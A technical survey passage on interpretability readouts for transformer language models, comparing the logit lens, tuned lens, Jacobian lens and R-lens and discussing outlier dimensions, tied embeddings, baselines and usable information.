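Transformer states often contain a few dimensions with far more variance than the rest, such as the two that dominate the covariance in Pythia 12B. Some researchers call these rogue dimensions, and they are spread unevenly across the layers. They affect the logit lens because the final normalisation divides the whole vector by the standard deviation of its entries.

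A state in the largest GPT-2 has 1,600 entries. If one entry is 400 and the rest have a spread of about 1, the standard deviation of the whole state is about 10, so normalisation shrinks the other entries to a tenth of their size. If those entries would otherwise have put the right token 5 logits ahead of a rival, the lead falls to half a logit and the odds drop from 148:1 to 1.6:1.

The large entry itself comes out at about 40. If it is similar at every position, it adds nearly the same amounts to the same tokens' logits throughout the text, creating another vocabulary bias. The full model can avoid both effects if later layers cancel the entry or if the learned gain for that dimension suits the entry's final value. At an earlier layer, the value may be quite different.

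Belrose and colleagues suggest that outlier dimensions might make logit-lens perplexity misleadingly high, but they don't measure how much of it outliers cause. Deleting the dimensions doesn't solve the problem, because earlier work they cite found that removing an outlier direction drastically harmed a model's performance.

Transfer penalties were higher for maps fitted on layers with the large outlier dimensions and tested on layers without them than for the reverse. This is plausibly because a map fitted where the large entries are nearly constant uses them as part of its constant term, and loses that part at layers where they are absent.

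### Tied embeddings

When a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding (weight tying), its state before the first layer is the current token's output vector. A token's vector usually has a larger dot product with itself than with other tokens' vectors, so the logit lens usually ranks the current token first.

In the two-token model, tying would make the starting state (4, 0) whenever the current token is A, with logits of 16 for A and 0 for B. If the text alternates between A and B, the next token is B, so the loss is 16 nats and the perplexity is almost 9 million. Real text rarely alternates like this, but it also rarely repeats a token immediately, so confidently predicting the current token again is nearly always wrong.

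In 2023, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. The likely reason is that both models have tied embeddings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes early predictions under the logit lens as diffuse, but in BLOOM 560M the input token received a very high probability at many layers and positions. Fitting a map doesn't always prevent this. Paulo and colleagues show an example from Mamba 130M in which a tuned lens still returns the input tokens in the early layers.

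In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) examined how tying changes the matrix by comparing two training runs of OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, one with tied embeddings and one without. They fitted a linear map to align the matrices, then measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for each token. The tied matrix was closer to the untied model's output matrix (average similarity 0.719) than to its input matrix (0.525). The ordering was the same when they compared GPT-Neo-2.7B, which ties, with Pythia 2.8B, which doesn't, with similarities of 0.637 to the output matrix and 0.507 to the input matrix.

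The cause appears to arise early in training. In the first 1,000 steps of a tied OLMo-1B, about 70% of the gradient reaching the shared matrix came from its use at the output. Lopardo and colleagues also trained a model with the input-side gradient multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, the shared matrix's similarity to the untied input matrix was 0.222, compared with 0.216 without the scaling, and its similarity to the untied output matrix was 0.369, compared with 0.384. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from one run with the scaling and one without.

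Using the tuned lens, Lopardo and colleagues found that early layers are harder to read in models that share one matrix between embedding and unembedding, even though the states in these models start out in the coordinates of the output. At the input layer, the KL divergence from the final prediction was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo and 7.0 in the untied one, and the difference narrowed only gradually over the first layers. They saw the same pattern when comparing GPT-Neo-2.7B with Pythia 2.8B and Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-8B, though the Qwen models also differ in size.

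Lopardo and colleagues conclude that early layers in tied models contribute less effectively to the residual stream, though they allow that later layers may make up for it. The 2.2-bit difference at the input layer also supports a narrower conclusion. The state there is only the current token's embedding, so it carries the same information in both OLMo models, namely which token it is. The difference must therefore come from how easily an affine map can turn each model's embeddings into a prediction, or from differences between the final predictions that the maps had to match. The second possibility remains open because the two runs used different versions of the training data.

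### Where the logit lens still fails

Work from 2025 and 2026 still reports unreadable early layers, but the depth at which the logit lens becomes useful varies widely. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) finds the correct next token from roughly the middle layers onwards. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025), a study of how irrelevant context misleads models, omits layers below 15 from one example because their predictions are not interpretable. *The Latin Substrate* reads the last ten layers, which are nearly a third of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B but an eighth of the 80 in Llama 3.1 70B.

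Readability also depends on the tokeniser. *The Latin Substrate* uses the older Llama 2 13B for its main visual example because that model's tokeniser represents Devanagari characters, used to write Hindi, as single tokens. Llama 3's tokeniser splits them into bytes, so the logit lens returns fragments that are hard to interpret. These fragments don't necessarily mean that something is wrong with the state, because the vocabulary has no single token for the lens to show.

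On some tasks the logit lens works well in the middle of a network. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) applied it to Llama 3.2 1B in a classification task with worked examples in the prompt. The lens gave the correct answer about 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11 of 16, whatever labels the examples had. By layer 14, accuracy had fallen to 49% even in the control condition, so later layers aren't always more readable. Naming the right label is also an easier test than perplexity, which penalises a readout that gives the right token too little probability even if it ranks that token first.

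GLM-5.2, a recent text model with 743 billion parameters and 78 layers, shows a failure that extends much deeper. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to this model by training only a small adapter between the two, leaving the language model unchanged. The adapter turns each image patch into a vector that takes the place of a token embedding. At each layer, the researchers compared the logits of "dog" and "cat" on patches showing one animal or the other, using six images of dogs and six of cats.

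Their score is the share of dog patches on which "dog" has a higher logit than "cat", minus the share of cat patches on which it does. Under the logit lens, the score was weak and unstable before about layer 50, and fell to zero near layer 25 and again around layers 41 to 43. Until about layer 45, "dog" had the higher logit even on cat patches, which shows vocabulary bias between the two words. The scaling effect of outlier dimensions cannot explain this bias, because dividing both logits by the same number doesn't change which is larger. The cause must be the directions or the average updates.

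Much of the information that the logit lens missed was available from the start. The Jacobian lens could already distinguish dogs from cats at the first layer. A linear classifier applied to the adapter's output separated the animal from its background with a score of 0.96 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Giving the classifier all 78 layers raised the score by at most 0.03.

Image tokens are a harsh test of the logit lens, however. Their average cosine similarity to the closest word embedding was 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors, so the adapter's output does not start in the coordinates that words use. A logit lens that fails on image tokens until layer 50 may become useful much earlier on ordinary text in the same model.

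Secondary accounts sometimes overstate how general the failures are. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. The OPT model in which Belrose and colleagues described the input echo has 125 million parameters, while the largest in the family has 175 billion.

### Size or architecture?

The following models all tie their embeddings, but the logit lens gives very different results on them, so tying alone doesn't predict which models the lens suits.

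| Model | Parameters | Result with the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 125 million | Often returns the input token in more than half the layers |
| BLOOM 560M | 560 million | Often returns the input token in more than half the layers |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | Correct label at layers 9 to 11 of 16 |
| GPT-2, largest version | 1.5 billion | Final top token usually ranks high by the middle |
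| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 2.7 billion | No interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32, with the last layer kept in |

Model size doesn't separate the successes from the failures either, since the two successes fall between the failures in size. The rows come from different tests, so they can't rank the models precisely, but GPT-Neo-2.7B does worse than the smaller GPT-2, which is hard to explain with a simple rule based on parameter count.

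Architecture can clearly matter at a fixed size. Mamba's early readouts, for example, are worse than RWKV's. But Paulo and colleagues attribute that difference to tying the embedding and unembedding weights, a design choice developers could change without altering the rest of the network. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether recurrent layers themselves are harder to read.

Larger models also tend not to tie their embeddings, since tying saves them a smaller share of their parameters. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 among the models that tie, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 among those that don't. Lopardo and colleagues note that the Qwen3 family switches from tied to untied embeddings between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so a plot of logit-lens quality against size in that family will also include the effect of untying.

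The image experiments have the same problem. When Lee and colleagues repeated the dog-and-cat test on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the logit lens worked better than the Jacobian lens in late layers, and the Jacobian lens was weak. The Jacobian lens had been far better in GLM-5.2. They don't attribute this difference to scale, because GLM-5.2 also belongs to a different family and was trained on a different reinforcement-learning task, and four models are too few to separate these explanations.

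Whether size or architecture matters more is still an open question. An experiment could answer it by training one architecture at several sizes, with and without tying, on the same data, and repeating each run with different random starting weights. The repeats are needed because the logit-lens curves of independently trained models vary even within the Pythia family. The two OLMo-1B runs are the closest available comparison, but they differ in training data, there is only one of each, and Lopardo and colleagues read them with the tuned lens instead of the logit lens.

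## Fitted readouts and how much of the gap they close

Some of the readout gap comes from coordinates that change between layers and from average updates that the logit lens leaves out. A map fitted to each layer can correct both. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues multiplies the state by a matrix A(ℓ), adds a constant vector b(ℓ), and then applies the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

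softmax( U · Norm( A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ) ) )

In the two-token model, the matrix can undo the swapped axes and the constant can add the missing average update. If these were the only causes of a real layer's gap, a fitted map would close it completely.

### Training the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues start every map at the identity, where A(ℓ) leaves the state unchanged and b(ℓ) is zero, so the tuned lens begins as the logit lens. They then train each map to minimise the KL divergence between the full model's prediction and the readout, keeping the model's own weights fixed.

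The map is fitted to imitate the model's own prediction, without using the actual next token. Fitting it to real tokens would reward it for picking up regularities in the text that the model never learned, and its score could then overstate what the model has learned.

Fitting the maps takes little compute. Belrose and colleagues train for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 65.5 million tokens in total, and evaluate on a separate part of the data. Fitting a full set of maps for one model takes under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

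Keeping the model's unembedding saves a lot of parameters. States in Pythia 6.9B have 4,096 entries, so each layer's matrix has 16.8 million parameters. New unembeddings would have about 205 million each, or 6.6 billion over 32 layers, nearly the size of the model. Belrose and colleagues also found that new unembeddings took considerably longer to train and often ended with a worse perplexity.

The fitted maps lowered perplexity and also brought the vocabulary bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B far below the logit lens's. The remaining gap can still be large, especially in early layers. Lopardo and colleagues measured a gap of 7.0 bits at the input layer of their untied OLMo-1B. On text that followed the model's own predictions, the readout's perplexity would be 128 times the full model's.

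A lens fitted to one model also works on fine-tuned versions of it. Belrose and colleagues combined the maps fitted on LLaMA 13B with the unembedding of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On chat data, the LLaMA maps did about as well as maps fitted on Vicuna. On general text, the KL divergence from Vicuna's final output was at worst 0.3 bits per byte higher with the LLaMA maps. Belrose and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning barely changes the representations that the lens uses. But at four bytes per token, 0.3 bits per byte is 1.2 bits per token, enough to more than double the perplexity at the worst layer.

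### Linear maps between layers

Din, Karidi and colleagues worked on a similar idea at the same time. In *Jump to Conclusions* (2023), they fit linear maps that predict a later layer's state from an earlier layer's. Predicting the last layer's state and applying the unembedding to it gives a next-token readout. Belrose and colleagues described the two methods as relatively similar but left comparing them for future work.

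The methods differ mainly in what the fit minimises. Din and colleagues minimise the squared distance between the predicted final state and the real one, which is not what perplexity measures. Suppose an early state in the two-token model leads to A nine times out of ten and to B otherwise. The best prediction of the final state by squared distance is the average, (0.9, 0.1), which the unembedding turns into a probability of 0.96 for A. The full model's average probability for A in these cases is only 0.89. A tuned lens can match that figure because its training penalises the overconfidence directly.

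Regression has the advantage of a simple solution. For a source state h and a target y, the best affine map has the slope

W = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov(y, h) records how the entries of y and h vary together. The same slope turns up again in the theory of the Jacobian lens, which involves no regression at all.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens at Anthropic in July 2026. They wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. For each layer they compute the matrix

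J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the state after layer ℓ at position t, and h(L, t′) is the final state at the same position or a later one. Each entry of the matrix gives the change in one entry of the final state when one entry of the earlier state increases slightly. The average runs over both positions and over a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each. The readout is

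softmax( U · Norm( J(ℓ) · h(ℓ) ) )

The computation needs one backward pass per entry of the state for each sequence, but no training. The thousand sequences contain only 128,000 tokens, about a five-hundredth of the number used to train the tuned lens. In the paper's own tests, a lens computed from just ten sequences found intermediate concepts better than the other two lenses did.

For their main test model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues take derivatives of the state just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes added noise. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which studies models trained to have hidden quirks, reuses lenses across fine-tuning much as Belrose and colleagues did. It fits one Jacobian lens per base model and pairs it with the fine-tuned model's unembedding.

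In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are noisy and mostly impossible to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts Sonnet 4.5's most informative range at about 38% to 92% of its depth. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts" in this range, none of which was the next token. In the last few layers, the readout switched to the next token.

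### Comparing the three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. A lens counted as a success on a prompt if the concept was among its top k tokens at any layer. They repeated this for a range of k and combined the results into one score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the concept first.

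The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. The tuned lens did worst. It found almost nothing on two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break, as one would expect of a lens trained to predict the next token.

The order was different for agreement with the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens was the best at every depth. The Jacobian lens was the worst, with a higher KL divergence through most of the network than the logit lens, which involves no fitting.

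One prompt requires the model to identify Mars before it can give the answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it showed only fragments of words. The tuned lens had "red" as its top token from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" at lower ranks in some layers. Gurnee and colleagues chose this prompt to illustrate the differences between the lenses, so it doesn't show how common those differences are.

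The tuned lens imitates the final output, so it should show the answer if an early state contains enough clues to guess it. The Jacobian lens shows what a state tends to make the model say, now or later. *Silent Alarm* (2026), a study of how models recognise danger, therefore warns against reading the Jacobian lens's output as a next-token prediction. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) applied this lens to the difference between states from paired prompts, one of which was ambiguous but didn't contain that word. The lens returned "ambiguous" and "ambiguity".

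Several design choices keep the Jacobian lens's next-token perplexity high. Averaging over later positions mixes in words that may come much later in the text. The lens also has no constant term. In the two-token model where later layers add (0, −2) everywhere, adding a constant doesn't change the derivative, so the derivative of the final state is the identity matrix. This makes the Jacobian lens the same as the logit lens, and its perplexity stays at 7.5. Stopping before the last layer probably adds error in models whose last layer rotates the state sharply.

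The later positions also account for much of the lens's success. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, notes that versions restricted to the current position only mildly outperformed the logit lens at finding intermediate concepts. After "Michael Jordan", for example, "basketball" is an unlikely next token but a plausible word a little later.

### When an average derivative equals a regression

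Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, gave a mathematical account of the lens in August 2026. They treat everything after layer ℓ as a function f, which takes a state to the average of the present and future final states. If the states follow a Gaussian distribution and f is reasonably well behaved, a result called Stein's lemma gives

average of ∂f/∂h = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

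The right-hand side is the regression slope W. For Gaussian states, the Jacobian lens would therefore use the same matrix as a linear regression onto present and future final states, but without the regression's constant term.

Real states are not Gaussian, and Yan and colleagues treat the resulting difference as an error. A second error arises because f is curved, so no linear map can match it exactly. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, both errors were smaller at layers closer to the output. Yan and colleagues use this to explain why early readouts fail.

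The review is more favourable about how the derivative differs from regression. A regression estimates what usually follows when a concept is present, so it includes whatever later layers compute from that concept. A derivative measures the effect of making the concept very slightly stronger, which is usually too small a change to set off the later computation, so the readout stays closer to what the state already holds.

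A small example shows how the two views fit together. Let a be the amount of "Mars" in a state, and suppose a later layer adds one unit of "red" whenever a is above 0.5. In real text, a is 0 or 1 with equal frequency. A regression of "red" on a has a slope of 1, so it maps "Mars" to "red". The derivative is 0 at both values because a slight change in a doesn't cross the threshold, so the Jacobian lens shows only "Mars". If a instead followed a Gaussian with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, the regression slope and the average derivative would both be about 0.8, and both methods would show "red" early.

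So the departure from the Gaussian case, which Yan and colleagues count as an error, keeps the answer out of the readout here. A related method from Gurnee and colleagues, the template lens, gives some support for this. It compares average states just before each of about 12,700 words to find a direction for each word, including multi-token words that the Jacobian lens can't represent. It relies on the same lemma and would approximate the Jacobian lens if states were Gaussian, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer too early.

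To see which positions contribute to the average, Yan and colleagues also measured the size of the derivative for each pair of source and target positions. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. They then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs and scored it in two ways. The next-token run is the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the last, at which the lens's top token is the true next token. The concept count is the number of layer and position combinations at which an intermediate concept is in the top ten.

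| Position pairs used in Qwen3-8B | Next-token run | Concept count |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| Largest 20% | 1.00 | 22.1 |
| Largest 1% | 0.98 | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.1 |
| Different positions only | 0.63 | 15.0 |

The first column shows how late the readout settles on the next token. On average, the readout matched the true token for about one layer, though positions where the model itself was wrong lower this figure. Keeping the largest fifth of the pairs raised the concept count by 18% overall but didn't help on questions that chain two facts. These results are averages over six tasks on one model, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

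### The R-lens

The noise in early layers may also come from the way derivatives accumulate through many layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a post on the Alignment Forum, changes three rules in the backward pass to limit this. The first treats the divisor in each normalisation as a constant. The second treats an activation function, the nonlinear step in a feedforward network, as multiplication by a fixed number. The third halves the derivatives where a layer multiplies two quantities, so that each gets half the credit for the product. For example, the product of 2 and 3 is 6, but multiplying each quantity by its ordinary derivative and adding the results gives 12, and halving the derivatives brings the total back to 6.

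According to the documentation of the released *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, matched lenses have forward-pass values that are identical to the last bit, so any difference between them comes from the backward rules. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) adds that the R-lens changes which directions stand out, especially in early layers, but reads into the same output coordinates and vocabulary.

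The post measures how often an intermediate concept is in the top ten at each layer, then averages over layers and types of question. The R-lens scored higher than the Jacobian lens on every model except the smallest one in each of the two architectures tested. Its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, on the word "sushi", while the Jacobian lens showed it only at layer 14.

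The post concludes that early layers contain concepts that the model could put into words, and that the Jacobian lens misses them. But reading out "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2 might only mean that the two words have similar vectors, not that the model has taken the first step in answering the question. Better evidence that the model uses the R-lens's directions is that removing them generally reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's directions.

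To estimate roughly how early a concept could be readable, the post also trained linear classifiers to tell ten concepts apart, such as ten athletes, and recorded the first layer with at least 99% accuracy. Concepts became readable closer to that layer with the R-lens than with the Jacobian lens. With the R-lens, landmarks were readable even before that layer, so the classifiers don't set a strict limit on how early a concept can be read.

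### Replications on Qwen and GPT-2

The review reports a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, done with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. The replication used 25 sequences of 128 tokens and skipped the first four tokens of each because their states were unusually large. They scored the readout by the harmonic mean of the concept's rank, which gives heavy weight to occasional successes, since ranks of 1 and 1,000 have a harmonic mean of about 2. They also swapped one concept for another and measured the change in the probability of the new correct answer.

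The results on prompts in other languages and on misspelled words replicated. Scores were poor on passages that evoke an unnamed concept, but the review counts this as a success because the test accepted only one answer and related words ranked well. The rhyming and arithmetic results did not replicate, which the review attributes to possible mistakes or a weaker model.

On questions that chain two facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. According to the review, the questions were probably too easy. If the vectors for France and Paris are closely related, changing one partly changes the other, so the test can't show that the model used France as an intermediate step to get to Paris.

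In an informal test on GPT-2 small and medium, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at almost every layer tested. The main metric was the median rank each lens gave the model's own top next token over 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. In early layers of the small model, the Jacobian lens ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it within roughly the top 50.

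This agrees with the original comparison, where the Jacobian lens was also the worst at predicting the next token. At layer 9 of the small model, the Jacobian lens also gave the tokens one to five places ahead log-probabilities about 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did, which is harder to reconcile with its purpose. The test didn't cover intermediate concepts, where the Jacobian lens did well in Sonnet 4.5, and models as small as GPT-2 may not form many. The result is still a reason not to assume that the lens works at every model size.

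### What a fitted map can add by itself

A fitted readout can lower perplexity without using the hidden state, most simply by learning how common each token is. In an invented example, the full model has a loss of 3.0 nats and the logit lens at an early layer has a loss of 14.0. A tuned lens reduces the early-layer loss to 7.3, closing 61% of the gap. But if a readout that always predicts the overall token frequencies has a loss of 7.4, only 0.1 nats of the improvement depends on the text.

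When Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant from their tuned lens in the first third of the network, its predictions became almost identical to the logit lens's. The matrix was effectively still the identity in those layers, so almost all of the improvement came from the constant, a vector that is the same at every position. This would also explain why Gupta and colleagues saw so many very frequent tokens in the tuned lens's early-layer predictions.

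Every plot of tuned-lens perplexity should include the perplexity of a readout based only on token frequencies. A map fitted to the input embeddings is a stricter baseline. The embedding identifies the current token, so the map can also learn which tokens tend to follow it. If a later layer's readout does no better than this map, its low perplexity is no evidence that the model has used the text before the current token.

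Rank-based metrics have the same weakness. In the GPT-2 test, setting all but the largest 1% of the Jacobian lens's entries to zero made it beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different top tokens appeared across the 60 prompts, all of them common filler such as commas and spaces. Counting distinct top tokens is a quick check for this.

A map can also memorise its training data. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can explain closed ones, fitted tuned lenses on one set of questions and compared them with the logit lens on another. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a further check, the control task, which gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that does well on random labels has enough capacity to memorise, so its score on the real task is weaker evidence about the model.

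Training a map on the model's own predictions keeps it from learning anything the full model hasn't learned, but the map can still learn steps that the model performs only in later layers. If later layers turn "Mars" into "red" and a linear map can do the same, the tuned lens will show "red" at a layer where the model has only reached "Mars". Fitting the map on text without the relevant facts makes this less likely. To find out whether the model itself uses "red" at that layer, one has to change the state there and check how the output changes.

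A fitted readout can also understate what a layer contains, because an affine map can't reproduce every later computation. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes an attention head whose output points towards the answer only after a later feedforward network has transformed it. The tuned lens gives such a head a low score even if the answer depends on it. A gap that remains after fitting may therefore reflect information that is already in the state but can only be extracted by a nonlinear step.

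## What later layers still have to compute

An affine map can rotate, stretch and shift the state at one position, but the rest of the model does more than that. Write h(ℓ, t) for the state at position t after ℓ layers, and G for everything that the later layers, the normalisation and the unembedding compute. The model's prediction at position t is

G( h(ℓ, 1), h(ℓ, 2), …, h(ℓ, t) )

The later layers receive only the hidden states at all positions so far, so these states together hold all the information about the text that the model will use. A lens receives only the state at the last position, so it can't retrieve a word that is still stored at another. An affine lens also can't perform the nonlinear steps that remain in the later feedforward networks. Part of the readout gap therefore remains even with the best affine fit.

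### Splitting the gap

The loss of the best affine readout divides the gap into a correctable part and a remaining part:

readout gap = (logit-lens loss − best affine loss) + (best affine loss − full-model loss)

As an invented example, suppose the logit lens has a loss of 9.0 nats at some middle layer, the best affine readout at that layer has a loss of 4.0, and the full model has a loss of 2.5. The affine readout then closes 5.0 nats of the 6.5-nat gap between the logit lens and the full model, leaving 1.5. The corresponding perplexities are about 8,100, 55 and 12.

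The correctable part can't be negative, because leaving the state unchanged is itself an affine map. The remaining part can be negative, because a map fitted to the true next-token distribution could in principle beat the model on some texts. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* warns that such a map may bring out mechanisms that the model doesn't use. The tuned lens avoids this because it is trained to match the model's output, but its loss on real text can't be lower than the best affine loss, so it tends to overstate the remaining part.

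The split doesn't cleanly separate coordinates from computation either, because any later step that an affine map can imitate counts towards the 5.0 nats.

### Usable information

In a strict sense, the single vector almost always contains the information. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last position. Their proof covers transformers that start from random weights and train for any finite number of gradient steps. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same state. A model cut off after its first few layers is still a transformer, so the result should also hold at intermediate depths, though not for the embeddings, which identify only the current token.

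Attention gives every earlier position some weight, however small, so a position's state contains a trace of each preceding word even in the early layers, but that trace may be hard to use. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for reconstructing prompts needs the states at all positions, and they leave efficient recovery from the last position's state alone to future work.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to what a predictor can do with it. They start from a predictive family V, the set of functions that the predictor may choose from. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average loss that any of them achieves at predicting Y from X:

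H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log f[X](Y)

The usable information is the improvement over predicting Y without X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If X is a layer's state, Y is the next token and V is the set of affine readouts, then H_V is the lowest loss an affine readout can achieve when predicting Y from X. A tuned-lens curve estimates H_V at each layer.

Xu and colleagues use encryption as their main example. An encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns almost nothing. Decryption therefore creates usable information. They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, the rule that no computation on a signal can increase its information about something else. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead describes the rule as still holding, since processing only makes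 existing information easier to use.

An affine readout can fail to predict a next token that the state fully determines. Suppose the state has two entries, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the next token is A if the entries match and B if they differ. Weights that raise A's score for (1, 1) lower it equally for (−1, −1), so the best affine readout gives each token a probability of one half, for a perplexity of 2. The product of the entries determines the token, so computing it lowers the perplexity to 1.

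Xu and colleagues also prove that enlarging the family never raises the entropy. If a readout adds a small network to the affine map, the network's output can be set to zero, so the best such readout does at least as well as the best affine map alone. The boundary between what a layer holds and what later layers compute therefore depends on the choice of readout. The table extends the earlier example, again with invented values.

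| Readout | Loss | Gap left over |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 9.0 nats | 6.5 nats |
| Best affine map | 4.0 nats | 1.5 nats |
| Best affine map plus small network, same vector | 3.3 nats | 0.8 nats |
| The model's own later layers, states at all positions | 2.5 nats | 0 |

The last row would be the same at every layer, because running the remaining layers on any layer's states reproduces the model's output. With that readout the curve is flat and gives no information about depth, so a layerwise curve is informative only because its readout is weaker than the model.

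A more flexible family of readouts also needs more data to give a reliable score, because the bound that Xu and colleagues give for the error from a finite sample loosens as the family becomes more complex.

Their definition also requires that the predictor be able to ignore its input, which keeps usable information from being negative. Affine readouts meet this condition, because a zero matrix leaves only the constant, but the logit lens does not. If a readout based on token frequencies has a loss of 7.4 nats in the example, subtracting the affine map's loss gives 3.4 nats of usable information, while subtracting the logit lens's loss gives −1.6. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) and *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (2024) both compute usable information layer by layer through the model's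 own output head. Their values can therefore rise across layers because a layer's coordinates have moved closer to the output's, even if an affine map could extract no more than before.

### Fitted and nonlinear readouts in practice

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) gives an idea of how much a fitted readout leaves for later layers to compute. It trained a new normalisation and output matrix at three depths of the 32-layer Mistral 7B and measured how often each readout's top token matched the full model's.

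| Depth | Original output head | Trained head |
|---|---|---|
| Block 15 | 5.5% | 30.2% |
| Block 23 | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| Block 27 | 33.7% | 49.4% |

With five layers left, the trained head still disagreed with the model about half the time. But each head was trained on only about 8,000 tokens, very little for a full output matrix, and a better-fitted head would probably have disagreed less.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried progressively stronger readouts on 72 combinations of model and task. The logit lens found the answer in 61 of them, a fitted lens found it in one more, and a two-layer network found it in another five. None of these readouts found the answer in the remaining five combinations. Function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its states, still worked there in 46% to 90% of cases.

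In one combination, the answer was among the top ten tokens 8.1% of the time with either lens and 91.2% with the network. The network also scored 34.6% on a control task with random labels, so part of its success came from memorising. According to the paper, a probe can reach about 88% on the top-ten measure by learning which answers are common, without using the state. The fitted lens could only rescale and shift each entry, which can't undo a rotation. A full affine map might therefore have found some of the five answers that only the network found.

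The same problem affects the "probe gap" proposed in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which is a two-layer network's accuracy minus a linear readout's. The paper treats a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding, but this holds only if the linear readout was fitted to the layer. If the readout is the plain logit lens, a simple rotation of the representation would also produce a large gap.

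### What attention has yet to move

A readout of one position's vector, linear or not, cannot in practice use a word if the information about it is still at another position. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested how deep into its layers a model depends on other positions. At a chosen layer, they replaced the states at all earlier positions with random vectors of the same length, left the current position unchanged, and let the model continue. If the model still answers correctly, the current position must already hold most of the information it needs.

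Three 32-layer models answered questions about the capitals of 194 countries as accurately as usual when the replacement came in roughly the top 30% of layers. Replacement in early layers reduced their accuracy to chance. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also replaced the state of "Italy" with that of "France" in a question about Italy's capital. The models answered "Paris" after an early swap and "Rome" after a swap in the top third.

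A gentler change froze the earlier positions' states at one layer and let later layers keep reading them. This did no harm when the freeze came at about half the depth or later. So between roughly 50% and 70% of the depth, the current position still seems to need information from earlier positions, but that information has already been computed. A single-vector readout in that range would miss it because it is stored at those earlier positions.

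The range depends on the task. For single-digit sums in Llemma 7B, a model specialised in mathematics, random vectors were harmless only in the top 10% of layers, and skipping attention from any layer upwards reduced accuracy to chance. On a reading-comprehension test, even freezing lowered Mistral 7B's performance unless it began after layer 30. A failure is weaker evidence than a success here, because random vectors may disrupt later layers as well as remove information.

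A readout can perform better when it has access to other positions. *ACL* (2026) fine-tuned BERT with a classifier at every layer and found that adding an attention layer to each classifier improved results at intermediate depths. The attention layer also adds parameters, which may explain part of the improvement.

### SimLens

*SimLens* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own upper layers as the readout. At the chosen layer, it keeps only the states of the start token and the last prompt token, whose next-token prediction is the answer, and runs them through the remaining layers and the unembedding. These layers can still perform their nonlinear steps, but they can't get any more information from the question.

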